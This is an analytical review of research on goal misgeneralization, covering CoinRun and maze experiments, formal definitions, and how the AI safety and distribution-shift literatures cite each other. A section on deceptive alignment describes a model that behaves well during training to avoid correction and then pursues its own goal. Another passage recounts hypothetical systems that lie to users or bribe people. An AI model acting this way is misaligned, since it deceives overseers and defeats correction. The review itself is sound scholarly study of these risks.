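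The designers choose the base objective, usually the reward, and training favors networks that score well on it. The network's own search uses a second objective, the mesa-objective, which no programmer specified. The inner alignment problem is getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is getting the base objective to match what the designers want.

In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It then enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. It might go to the blue doors. If it instead goes reliably to the red objects, its capabilities have generalized but its objective hasn't. It might also fail to generalize at all, a possibility mentioned in a footnote.

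Mikulik (2019), one of the co-authors, developed this contrast in a short forum post, *2-D Robustness*. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the extent to which a system keeps working in new conditions, and on that scale more is always better. Mikulik proposed separate axes for capabilities and alignment. On this view, robust capabilities help only as far as the goal is robust too, and designers might prefer a system that becomes completely confused in a new situation to one that competently pursues the wrong objective. Mikulik conceded that the two axes, unlike the single scale, did not yet have clear measurements.

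### Telling agents from devices

Langosco and colleagues tried to make their definition measurable. Its formal version compares two explanations of an agent's trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions it passes through. They adapted the method from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others.

Under one explanation, the system is an "agent" that acts to obtain some reward R. Under the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule d from observations to actions. An observer knows neither R nor d, and so averages over the possibilities, weighting each by a prior probability η:

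p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer which rewards best explain the behavior.

Suppose something walks twelve steps along a staircase-shaped corridor, alternately up and right, on a grid of 400 squares. A device that detects only what is directly ahead of it faces a wall at every step, so its rule always gives the same action and matches at most half the walk. Even with the most favorable rate of random moves, the device has at most about a one in 3 million chance of taking this walk. An agent heading to a square picked at random from the 400 has about a one in 3,900 chance, if every rate of random moves from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent explanation is therefore much better,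 even though the observer did not know in advance where the walker was going.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of trajectory. The table gives the negative logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Trajectories | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
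| Goal moved, walker goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, walker wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, walker goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly classifies only the wanderer as a device. It gives the same result for the walkers in the second and fourth rows, which differ only in their reward.

However, the researchers scripted these trajectories rather than taking them from a trained network. The competent walkers took shortest paths, while the wanderer took random steps and followed a memorized route only if it happened to cross one. The table therefore shows that the formula works on clear cases. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments, and they relied on less formal evidence for CoinRun. CoinRun would also be a harder case, because a rule as simple as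 "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" might count as a device.

### A definition based on capabilities

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems without rewards, such as a language model that learns from examples in its prompt. They say that a model is capable of a task in some setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the test setting:

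- the model is capable of the intended goal
- its behavior is not consistent with that goal
- its behavior is consistent with some other goal

Neither definition requires a mesa-optimizer. They differ mainly in the first condition, which Langosco and colleagues leave out. For example, a CoinRun agent might reach the end of every level but be unable to detect a coin unless there is a wall beside it. If the agents-and-devices test classified it as an agent, its failure to collect coins in the open would be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under the other definition, that would depend on whether a little further training taught the agent to collect them. If this took as long as training from scratch, the agent would lack an ability that the intended goal requires, so this would be a capability failure.

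The extra condition makes the category more precise but harder to check, since someone has to tune the model and decide what counts as quick. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

### What the trained agents did

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents ran past the coin to the end of the level. To investigate what the agents were pursuing, the researchers measured how often they would touch the coin by accident if it were invisible. The agents touched visible coins more often than this, so they weren't completely indifferent to the coin. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs, the average reward was nearly the same whether or not the agent could see the coin.

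The agents had two outputs that were trained together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. For further evidence, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

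This would fit an agent that was trying to reach the final wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and ran straight through every time, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall". This result helps identify the behavior, but it also complicates the idea that the agent had a single goal.

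In the cheese maze, the agent still went to the top right corner when Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere. In the yellow-line maze, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek later noticed a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the network receives it, which made lines vanish about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. The agent may sometimes have gone to the gem because it was the only object it could detect. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to remove this difference, most of their agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility did not fully explain the preference.

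The keys and chests agent collected more keys than it needed. The game also shows pictures of the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Chasing the pictures is strong evidence that keys attracted the agent, but it is hardly competent behavior.

Shah and colleagues' example of the agent that followed its partner is more convincing in this respect. During training, the expert partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent had to remember the order as well as follow. The designers didn't reward following, but they did train the network to predict the partner's relative position as a side task, which probably made the partner more prominent in what it learned. In the test, an "anti-expert" partner took the worst possible order and never disappeared. The agent followed it, crossing the obstacles skillfully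 but scoring far below an agent moving at random.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. So the same trained agent can show both kinds of failure, depending on what changes. Shah and colleagues also describe two gridworld agents, but in those cases the agents' own actions helped cause the shift. One kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and the other cut down every tree.

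### Whether competent failures do more harm

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop abstract by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, made the main case for a separate category. It argued that these failures carry different risks from the usual robustness problems, because the agent uses its capabilities to pursue the wrong objective rather than failing to do anything useful.

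This argument is most persuasive for harm that takes many steps. If a disaster requires 20 particular choices in a row, with four options each time, an agent acting at random has about one chance in a trillion of causing it. A competent agent might cause it almost every time if pursuing its proxy goal involves making those same choices.

The anti-expert experiment supports the argument, because following the partner produced a large negative reward, while doing nothing or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen the worst partner they could. In CoinRun, an agent that competently runs to the end does no worse than one that falls into a pit. Both miss 10 points, and the first is more likely to hit the coin by accident. The keys and chests agent still earned some reward. Incompetence can also be fatal, as in the earlier example of a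 car that doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The harm depends on what the system controls and what its proxy leads it to do, so competence makes the worst case worse, but not always the typical case.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the worst case with two hypothetical systems. An assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user, and during the pandemic it lies to her about vaccines so that she will agree to dine out. A much more capable programming system learns to get people to click "merge" on its code, and eventually steals billions of dollars to bribe them. Shah and colleagues consider this story implausible as written, and say only that they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

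Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a premise of the severity argument, which is that highly capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing. They gave language models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs in every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Error-incoherence is their term for the share of error due to variance. Suppose a model passes a particular software test with probability s. Its error, measured as the average squared difference from a perfect result, is 1 − s. Bias accounts for (1 − s)² of that and variance for s(1 − s), so the model's incoherence is s. A model that always fails the test has an incoherence of 0, and one that passes nine times out of ten has an incoherence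 of 0.9.

Hägele and colleagues found that models from 2025 failed more incoherently when they reasoned for longer or took more actions on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. This was also true between longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Size had mixed effects. In one family of models, larger versions were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

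This weakens the severity argument, because it suggests that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal may account for a smaller share of failures than safety researchers feared. But it doesn't test the argument directly. These tasks weren't designed to separate an intended goal from a proxy, and bias isn't evidence of a goal, because a model that holds a false belief also gives the same wrong answer every time. Error-incoherence is also a proportion, so a rare but consistent failure could still cause most of the harm if its consequences were bad enough.

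### Whether better capabilities make it worse

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give a different reason for separating the two failures. They argue that reducing one may increase the other. For example, better predictions can help an agent with a biased reward model plan toward the wrong goal.

Ngo and colleagues use the example of PlaNet, an agent with separate models for prediction and reward. It estimates the current state from its observations and proposes many sequences of actions. A transition model predicts where each sequence would lead, and a reward model estimates how much reward it would bring. PlaNet then refines its proposals using these estimates.

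Better capabilities, such as a better transition model, reduce the true reward only when the plan that the reward model ranks highest is worse than what the agent would otherwise do by mistake. Suppose the top-ranked plan is really worth 0 and the plans the agent carries out by mistake are worth 2 on average. If the agent carries out the top-ranked plan with probability q, its expected true reward is 2(1 − q), so raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers that reward from 1 to 0.2. If the top-ranked plan were worth 5, the same improvement would raise the true reward from 3.5 to 4.7.

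A critic can point out that something similar happens in systems that aren't agents. An image classifier that has learned to look for rulers instead of tumors will make more consistent mistakes as it gets better at detecting rulers. The safety researchers' best answer is that the classifier's mistakes are still limited to one wrong label per image, while a planner with a better model of the world can reach outcomes that were previously beyond it, including some its designers never considered.

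The CoinRun experiments don't test this argument. Those agents had no separate transition model, and the actor and critic shared most of their network, so nobody could improve the agent's predictions without also affecting its goal. Ngo and colleagues use the two-model agent to build intuition about such networks. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* predicted more broadly that capability failures might disappear as systems grow while alignment failures get worse. Hägele and colleagues' mixed results on model size don't support this as a general rule.

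If the argument is right, it affects the choice of remedies. Engineers who work on robustness normally try to keep a system working in unfamiliar conditions. But Mikulik's two axes suggest that when they can't verify its goal, it may be safer to let the system stop working.

### What a correct reward leaves open

Both papers from 2022 emphasize that goal misgeneralization can happen even if the reward is correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a version of this. The total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true reward. In all other levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. As before, α and β are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and in later use. Real training rarely finds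 the best policy, so the proof assumes it can return any policy within ε of the best average reward.

According to the theorem, if α ≤ ε, training may return a policy that is optimal for the proxy in later use but falls short on the true goal by more than βC. This is because a policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average training loss is at most α. With α = 0.5%, ε = 1%, β = 1 and C = 0.8, training could return an agent that is within half a percentage point of perfect in training and later loses more than 80 points out of 100.

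The theorem shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is, because it leaves out the inductive biases that lead training to one policy over another. It is also a limited answer to the critics, because an image classifier trained on correct labels can still rely on the background. Correct rewards distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where the reward itself is wrong, but not from older kinds of distribution shift.

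With real systems, it can be hard to establish that the reward was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had learned to be informative because nearly all its training questions were innocent. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rewarded the same advice. One of the model's developers guessed that ratings of such answers had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

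Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which training can fail to distinguish two goals even though the data contains enough information to do so. In training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that values button presses and an agent that values light will both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward. The training record shows that the reward is for light, because it arrives when the lamp turns on, not when the button is pressed. But training can't use that information if it selects agents only by what they do.

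This is still underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because two policies do equally well in training. The example also shows one reason the problem can persist even when a careful reader of the data could solve it. Designers might remedy this by training a separate model to predict the reward, since that model has to get the timing right and will favor the lamp over the button. Hubinger and colleagues caution that a learned reward model can still be wrong in new situations.

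### Agents that behave well in order to avoid correction

Deceptive alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues call it, is the possibility least like ordinary dataset shift. They describe a robot on a 3-by-3 grid that can go to corner A or corner B. The designers want it to go to A, but its mesa-objective is to reach B as many times as possible over five runs. Training corrects the robot after each of the first two runs if it went to B, and its weights are fixed for the last three.

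If the robot goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it does better by its own standard. A robot that understood this arrangement would behave perfectly throughout training. Three conditions have to hold:

- its objective extends beyond the next update to its weights
- it has some model of the objective that training selects for
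- it expects the threat of modification to end

In most cases of distribution shift, a model fails because its inputs have changed in a way that matters to the task. A deceptive agent would look for any sign that training was over, including differences irrelevant to the task, such as a longer run or a larger store of memories. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the shift would only reveal a problem that was already there. More varied training might not remove the problem, because the agent could improve its score by learning more about what the designers reward without coming to value those things.

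A critic can still describe the result in older terms. The robot follows the rule "go to A during training and to B afterwards", which has the same form as Goodman's grue. The error bound from domain adaptation guarantees nothing here either, because this rule and "always go to A" agree throughout training and always disagree afterwards. But the older theory does not explain why training might favor such a rule, and that explanation depends on an agent that plans.

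This view also leads to a remedy that focuses on the network's internals. Shah and colleagues note that a deceptive model must in some sense represent the fact that its designers would disapprove, since otherwise it would have no reason to deceive them. Researchers might be able to find that information inside the network, or train other models to expose it. A classifier that relies on snow to identify wolves has no representation of what its designers intended, so researchers could discover that it was using the snow but could not find that kind of information inside it.

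The arguments about deception had much less evidence behind them than the CoinRun result. Hubinger and colleagues described their work in 2019 as speculative and said that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization, and there is no sign that the CoinRun agent was being deceptive about its goal.

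## What the two research communities cited, and how the first papers were received

The experiments don't settle whether goal misgeneralization deserves its own category, but the complaint that safety researchers ignored the older literature is easier to check. It is true of some papers but not others, and the oldest of these papers has the fullest treatment of dataset shift.

The table covers nine works that a specialist in distribution shift might expect to find. One of them, *Unbiased look at dataset bias* (2011) by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, is a well-known study of how image collections differ. "Too early" means that the older field had not yet published the work.

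| Work | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | CoinRun paper, 2021 version | CoinRun paper, 2022 version | *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shimodaira (2000), importance weighting | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Quiñonero-Candela and others (2009), dataset shift | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ben-David and colleagues (2010), error bound | No | No | No | No | No |
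| Torralba and Efros (2011), dataset bias | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Peters and colleagues (2015), invariant prediction | No | No | No | No | No |
| Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), invariant risk minimization | Too early | Too early | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geirhos and colleagues (2020), shortcut learning | Too early | Too early | No | Yes | No |
| D'Amour and colleagues (2020), underspecification | Too early | Too early | No | Yes | Yes |
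| Kirk and colleagues (2021), reinforcement learning survey | Too early | Too early | Too early | Yes | No |

None of the five reference lists includes the paper on the error bound or the one on invariant causal prediction, which are the sources of two of the critics' best technical arguments. But these omissions don't prove that any of the lists leaves out the whole field, since each may include other work on the same subject.

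### The 2016 agenda and the 2019 paper

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and others, has a full section on distribution shift. It considers a model that is trained on one distribution and then used on another. The goal is for the model to do well on the second distribution and to recognize when it is doing badly. The section describes importance weighting, citing Shimodaira and the 2009 book, and warns that the resulting estimates can have very large or even infinite variance unless the two distributions are close. It also objects that the covariate shift assumption cannot be tested without labels from the new distribution, so a system that relies on it could fail without warning.

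The alternatives they discuss include models that make assumptions about only part of a distribution. In linear regression, for example, a modeler can assume that the errors average zero at every input and assume nothing else about their distribution. The true coefficients then give the lowest squared error however the inputs shift. The agenda also cites two papers on domain adaptation by John Blitzer, a co-author of the error bound, and work on causality by Léon Bottou and Jonas Peters, who both helped develop the invariance methods.

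"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers the older research on distribution shift about as thoroughly as a general agenda could be expected to, but its examples are mostly mistakes of perception or judgment. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings transcribes noisy ones wrongly but with high confidence. An agent running a power grid wrongly perceives a shortage in one region and overloads the grid. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors uses the same harsh materials in an office. The robot example comes closest to goal misgeneralization, but the paper doesn't separate what the robot is trying to do from how well it does it. Some safety researchers therefore already knew the shift literature when others proposed that distinction.

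Hubinger and colleagues made much less use of the older research on distribution shift. None of their 35 references is a work on dataset shift, and eight are blog posts or web pages by other safety researchers. They cite only the 2016 agenda for the meaning of robustness to distributional shift, though a reader could find Shimodaira through the agenda's references. They could have cited the 2009 book, the error bound and invariant causal prediction. Invariant risk minimization appeared a month after their paper, and the work on underspecification and shortcut learning came out later, in 2020.

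The omission matters most in their account of proxy goals, which uses causal graphs without citing any causality research. They describe a cleaning robot that values sweeping dusty floors. Sweeping makes the floor clean, so the robot does well in training, but later it might scatter the dust to have more to sweep. Another robot values dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, cleaning the floor is the easiest way to get dust, but later the robot might vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. In general, some variable X increases both what the robot values and what the designers want.

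If X is distinct from both, it is a common cause, a standard explanation of spurious correlation. Hubinger and colleagues could have used Peters and colleagues' results to identify which training environments would expose a proxy.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" compares the problem it describes with the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, and suggests that a solution to one would probably resemble a solution to the other. It cites Amin and Singh's proposal to observe an agent in a range of environments as research that might apply. Inverse reinforcement learning is a reasonable comparison for a paper about objectives, but choosing it meant overlooking the literature on classifiers, where researchers had studied ambiguous training data for years.

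### Two versions of the CoinRun paper

The CoinRun experiments first appeared in 2021, when the researchers still called the failure a lack of "objective robustness". Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey wrote the longer version from June of that year with Jack Koch, Jacob Pfau and James Le. The paper's first paragraph presents the subject as out-of-distribution robustness and lists three names under which others had studied it, including distributional shift and domain generalization. Its discussion of related work begins with the safety community's work on learned optimization and calls Hubinger and colleagues' paper the main inspiration.

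Out-of-distribution robustness is the fifth of six topics in the related work section. The discussion distinguishes covariate shift from concept shift and explains that no model can generalize to arbitrary new inputs, so researchers must make assumptions about which environments might come up, such as that only covariate shift can occur or that the causes of the output work the same way everywhere. This account is based mainly on a paper by David Krueger and others on risk extrapolation, a method that favors models with similar losses across training environments.

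The researchers then suggest that this method and invariant risk minimization might reduce the failure by helping an agent learn the true causes of its reward. This suggestion was already in the 2021 version and is very close to the critics' causal argument. The researchers added a distinction between failures of capability and failures of objective, which they presented as two possible results of learning a spurious correlation.

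Even so, the 2021 list of 36 references omits several works that a specialist would have expected. Langosco and colleagues' 2022 version has 61 references, including the 2009 book, the study of dataset bias, and the papers on underspecification and shortcut learning. It also adds Kirk and colleagues' survey, a benchmark of corrupted images, and a study that tested image classifiers on newly collected ImageNet photographs. Most of these citations appear only on the eighth page. The researchers had already run the main experiments by 2021, so the added works probably helped them relate their results to earlier research more than they influenced the experiments' design.

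The name also changed between the two versions. The old one came from a 2020 forum post by Hubinger. Langosco and colleagues credit Rohin Shah, the lead author of the other 2022 paper, with proposing "goal misgeneralization". The new name includes "generalization", a standard term in machine learning, but it also makes the failure sound more like a separate discovery.

The 2021 version concedes that deep reinforcement learning researchers may generally know that such failures are possible. It claims only that nobody had demonstrated one empirically and that people had seldom discussed them as a distinct type. Both versions describe their results as the first "explicit" demonstrations, which leaves room for older examples that nobody had recognized. The 2021 version also allows that a better classification may replace the distinction between objectives and capabilities. Critics who accuse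 the team of announcing a new phenomenon therefore overstate its claim.

### What Shah and colleagues left out

*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, is harder to judge. It describes the failure as a subproblem of robustness, whether researchers approach robustness as distributional shift, underspecification or spurious correlation. It cites the relevant section of the 2016 agenda for distributional shift, and D'Amour and colleagues for underspecification. For spurious correlation, it refers readers to its own appendix on image classifiers, which cites the original studies of tumors, pneumonia and wolves. Its 57 references do not include Geirhos and colleagues' paper on shortcut learning.

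Ben-David appears only as co-author of a textbook, which Shah and colleagues cite for the theorem that no learning method can do well on every possible problem. They also cite work on ensembles, on classifiers that can decline to answer, and on training robots in varied simulations. The gap is therefore narrower than the critics' complaint suggests. The main omissions are the dataset shift book, work on causal invariance, and the survey of generalization in reinforcement learning.

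Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data, but they recognize that designers can't anticipate every kind of variety that will matter. They use image classification as evidence of how often people fail to anticipate it. Researchers on domain generalization had worked on the same problem for years, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already found that specialized methods did no better than careful ordinary training. The paper doesn't cite that result, which would have strengthened its warning.

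### How other researchers responded

The 2021 team met through AI Safety Camp, a program that brings people together for research projects. They mainly hoped to convince machine learning researchers who study out-of-distribution robustness, and expected that many safety researchers would already find the point obvious. The experiments can be read partly as an attempt to support the safety researchers' argument with the kind of evidence that robustness researchers would accept.

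Safety researchers on their own forum welcomed the results, and some offered useful technical criticism. One commenter noticed that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels cut the failures of objective to about a third. They also asked why agents got stuck or died more often as random coins became more common in training. They suggested that a few random coins might teach an agent that running right isn't enough before it has learned what to do instead. If that is correct, a little extra variety can replace some failures of objective with failures where the agent gets stuck or dies.

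Another commenter found a distribution shift that the team had not intended. To study a network's internals, the team had taken an agent that other researchers had trained on the original CoinRun and tested it on levels built from the later Procgen version, which looks slightly different. The agent therefore faced a change in appearance as well as a moved coin, and either could have affected how its network responded to coins. The main results don't have this problem, because the team trained and tested its own agents on the Procgen version.

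The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading conferences, lists a short version by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey from 2021. In 2022 it accepted the full paper by Langosco and colleagues as a poster. The first keyword in the listing is robustness in deep learning, so the team presented its work to robustness researchers under the name of their own field. Later keywords include deep and inverse reinforcement learning and a category that combines fairness and safety. Acceptance shows that the reviewers found the paper worth publishing, but not that they considered the failure distinct from dataset shift.

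Some machine learning researchers have since accepted the team's result that the failure happens, but without adopting the distinction. They treat the failure as a problem they already knew. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, for example, discusses it in a passage on spurious correlations. Robert Kirk, the lead author of the survey of generalization in reinforcement learning, gave the team feedback on a draft, but the survey never cited the paper.

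### People who worked in both fields

Kirk's feedback also shows that the two communities were never completely separate. The clearest example is David Krueger, who commented on the 2016 agenda and in 2018 co-wrote another safety agenda, on learning rewards from people, with Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and others. Hubinger and colleagues took the term "reward-result gap" from the 2018 agenda. It means the difference between the reward designers train a system on and the reward an observer would infer from its behavior, so it is an early description of a misgeneralized goal.

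Krueger then led the work on risk extrapolation, which belongs to research on distribution shift. Krueger also worked with Tegan Maharaj and Leike on shifts that learning systems cause themselves. The 2021 version of the CoinRun paper cites both projects, although Krueger was not yet one of its authors. Krueger had joined the team by the time of the ICML paper by Langosco and colleagues. Given this background, Krueger may have helped lengthen the list of older works, but the two versions don't show who added which reference.

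Other careers cross the same boundary:

- Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked with Percy Liang on estimating a model's error on a new distribution from unlabelled data. Shah and colleagues later thanked Steinhardt for feedback on their paper.
- Amodei had found that training a speech recognizer on several distributions helped it with new ones, and the agenda uses that result as an example.
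- D. Sculley co-wrote a 2014 paper on the long-term costs of maintaining machine learning systems. The agenda's complaint about brittle contracts draws on it, and Sculley was later one of D'Amour's co-authors on underspecification.
- Everitt, who worked on the 2018 agenda, later proved the theorem about robust agents and causal models with Richens.

These connections count against the idea that safety researchers worked in isolation and discovered dataset shift by accident. They don't excuse any particular omission, since one well-read colleague can't ensure that a whole community knows the same literature. They may make the omissions harder to excuse, because Hubinger and colleagues cited a safety agenda that would have led them directly to the older work.

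### Learned goals in a survey of distribution shift

The older field's attention to safety research is also selective. In their 2025 survey of distribution shift and AI safety, Liu and colleagues divide shifts by cause into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift. They look for two kinds of connection between these shifts and safety. In a one-way connection, a method for handling a shift also helps achieve a safety aim. In a two-way connection, the shift and the safety problem are defined so similarly that researchers can convert one into the other and exchange methods.

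Their safety problems fall into four groups:

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Security | Using AI to protect systems and data from cyberthreats |
| Fairness | Avoiding prejudice against individuals or groups |
| Trustworthiness | Meeting users' expectations in a way that someone can verify |
| Democracy | Giving more people access to AI and its benefits |

None of these definitions refers to the goal that a system has learned. Liu and colleagues acknowledge many other safety issues, and mention that earlier writers had connected alignment with distribution shift. Their choice of groups still shows how differently the two communities use the word "safety". For example, they count data pruning as a contribution to democracy because cheaper training would let more researchers examine advanced systems for risks. Someone worried about misgeneralized goals might welcome that, but would be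 unlikely to group it with the problem of an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralization would fit easily into this scheme, since Liu and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both describe a model as a function from inputs to outputs. A proxy goal that matches the intended one only in training would most naturally count as a spurious correlation. It would be harder to classify spurious correlations as goal misgeneralization, because they can also make a model incompetent, and the average losses that Liu and colleagues compare don't distinguish incompetence from competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

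## Whether goals and capabilities can be told apart

A critic can describe the CoinRun agent without mentioning goals by saying that it learned to run when the ground ahead was clear and to jump when it met an obstacle, and that moving the coin changed neither habit. If a list of features and responses predicts everything an agent does, saying that it "pursued the end of the level" adds nothing, and the critics are right that goal misgeneralization is just reliance on the wrong feature. To answer them, safety researchers need cases where attributing a goal to an agent predicts its behavior better than such a list does.

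In principle, an agent's behavior can show whether it has a goal or only responds to familiar features. If someone blocks the usual route, an agent heading for a destination should look for another way there, while an agent that only responds to familiar features should get stuck or carry on as before. If the agent has a goal, changing the destination inside it should also redirect all its skills at once. But a critic can keep adding features until the list fits the behavior, and a safety researcher can always invent a goal that fits, so a prediction counts only if someone could have made it before seeing the result.

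### Many goals fit the same behavior

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines an agent's training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent acted optimally in every state it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. If rewards can depend on actions, as they can in Langosco and colleagues' definition, even a random twitch is optimal under a reward function that rewards that twitch.

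The agents-and-devices test uses prior probabilities to limit such contrived explanations, but its result then depends on those probabilities. In the grid experiment, the walker that went to the goal's old location scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, where lower is better. If the list of devices had included a rule that reproduced its walk exactly, with a prior probability of one in 1,000, the device score would have been at most 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), and the test would have classified the walker as a device.

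Nobody knows what a fair prior over goals would be for a network that receives pixels. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful one is generally hard to define. They also say that training agents on a goal and recording what they do would be a more realistic way to estimate how likely that goal makes a given behavior, but they consider the calculation intractable.

A list of plausible goals may also leave out the right one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, a gridworld agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, but it collected fewer than an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum. That sounds more like a measure of how strongly shields and apples attract the agent than a description of something it is trying to achieve.

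The safety researchers' distinction between goals and capabilities is harder to apply to image classifiers. Shah and colleagues were inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as if it had purposes when that helps predict its behavior. In this sense, their tumor classifier can have the goal of detecting rulers, but saying so doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from knowing that it uses rulers as a feature.

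Langosco and colleagues concede that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in supervised learning. They mention adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a classifier to give the wrong answer. The alteration might exploit a defect in the classifier, which would be a capability failure. Or the classifier might be correctly detecting a pattern that people don't notice but that predicted the label in training, which is closer to a misgeneralized goal. They argue that the division is clearer in reinforcement learning, because capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding what earns reward.

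Goals and capabilities are easiest to tell apart when the goal varies from task to task. In *What is inner alignment?*, Leike imagines a language model that learns to play new board games from written rules. To win, it has to work out the object of the game and then plan its moves. If it misunderstands an unfamiliar description, it can plan very well and still lose. An experimenter could change the sentence that states the object and leave the rules about moving pieces alone. A description of a good player in terms of its goal would then need only one change, while a list of its responses to board positions might need changes almost everywhere.

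### Wentworth's argument and Ngo's reply

Even if some systems do have goals, it may be unnecessary to blame failures on them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues this in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, a forum post that predates the name "goal misgeneralization". It starts from the policy that earns the most reward in training:

π* = argmax_π E[Σₜ rₜ | π]

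Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the expectation is over the training distribution. Suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly in use. If the policy does as well as π* in training, the reward and the training environments together failed to exclude bad behavior, which Wentworth calls an outer alignment failure. If it does worse than π*, the training algorithm failed to optimize fully. These are the only two possibilities, so an inner goal seems unnecessary to explain the failure.

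Wentworth's examples come from human evolution. Wanting birth control did not reduce reproductive fitness in the ancestral environment, where birth control pills didn't exist, so the modern conflict with fitness comes from a change of environment. Masturbation was possible then and presumably wasted some effort, so full optimization would probably have removed it. CoinRun resembles the birth control example because running to the end was a perfect strategy on the training levels, and so does a deceptive agent that behaves perfectly until training stops. Wentworth leaves learned optimizers only one special role, exploiting weaknesses in the training algorithm, much as some genes bias inheritance in their own favor at a cost to the organism.

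Richard Ngo objected in the comments that this makes outer alignment far too broad. Training environments never match real use exactly, so almost any failure that first appears in use would count. Ngo preferred to call a failure an outer alignment problem if the training reward, or a natural extension of it, would have been high for the bad behavior. It is an inner alignment problem if the reward would have been low but the agent is a mesa-optimizer that deliberately chose the behavior to further its own goals. Ngo regarded any other failure as a robustness problem, not an alignment problem.

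Ngo's scheme supports the critics on CoinRun. Running past the coin earns no reward, so this is not an outer alignment failure. Langosco and colleagues don't claim that their agent is a mesa-optimizer, so it isn't clearly an inner alignment failure either. Unless someone shows that the agent chose its route deliberately, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization is only a robustness problem.

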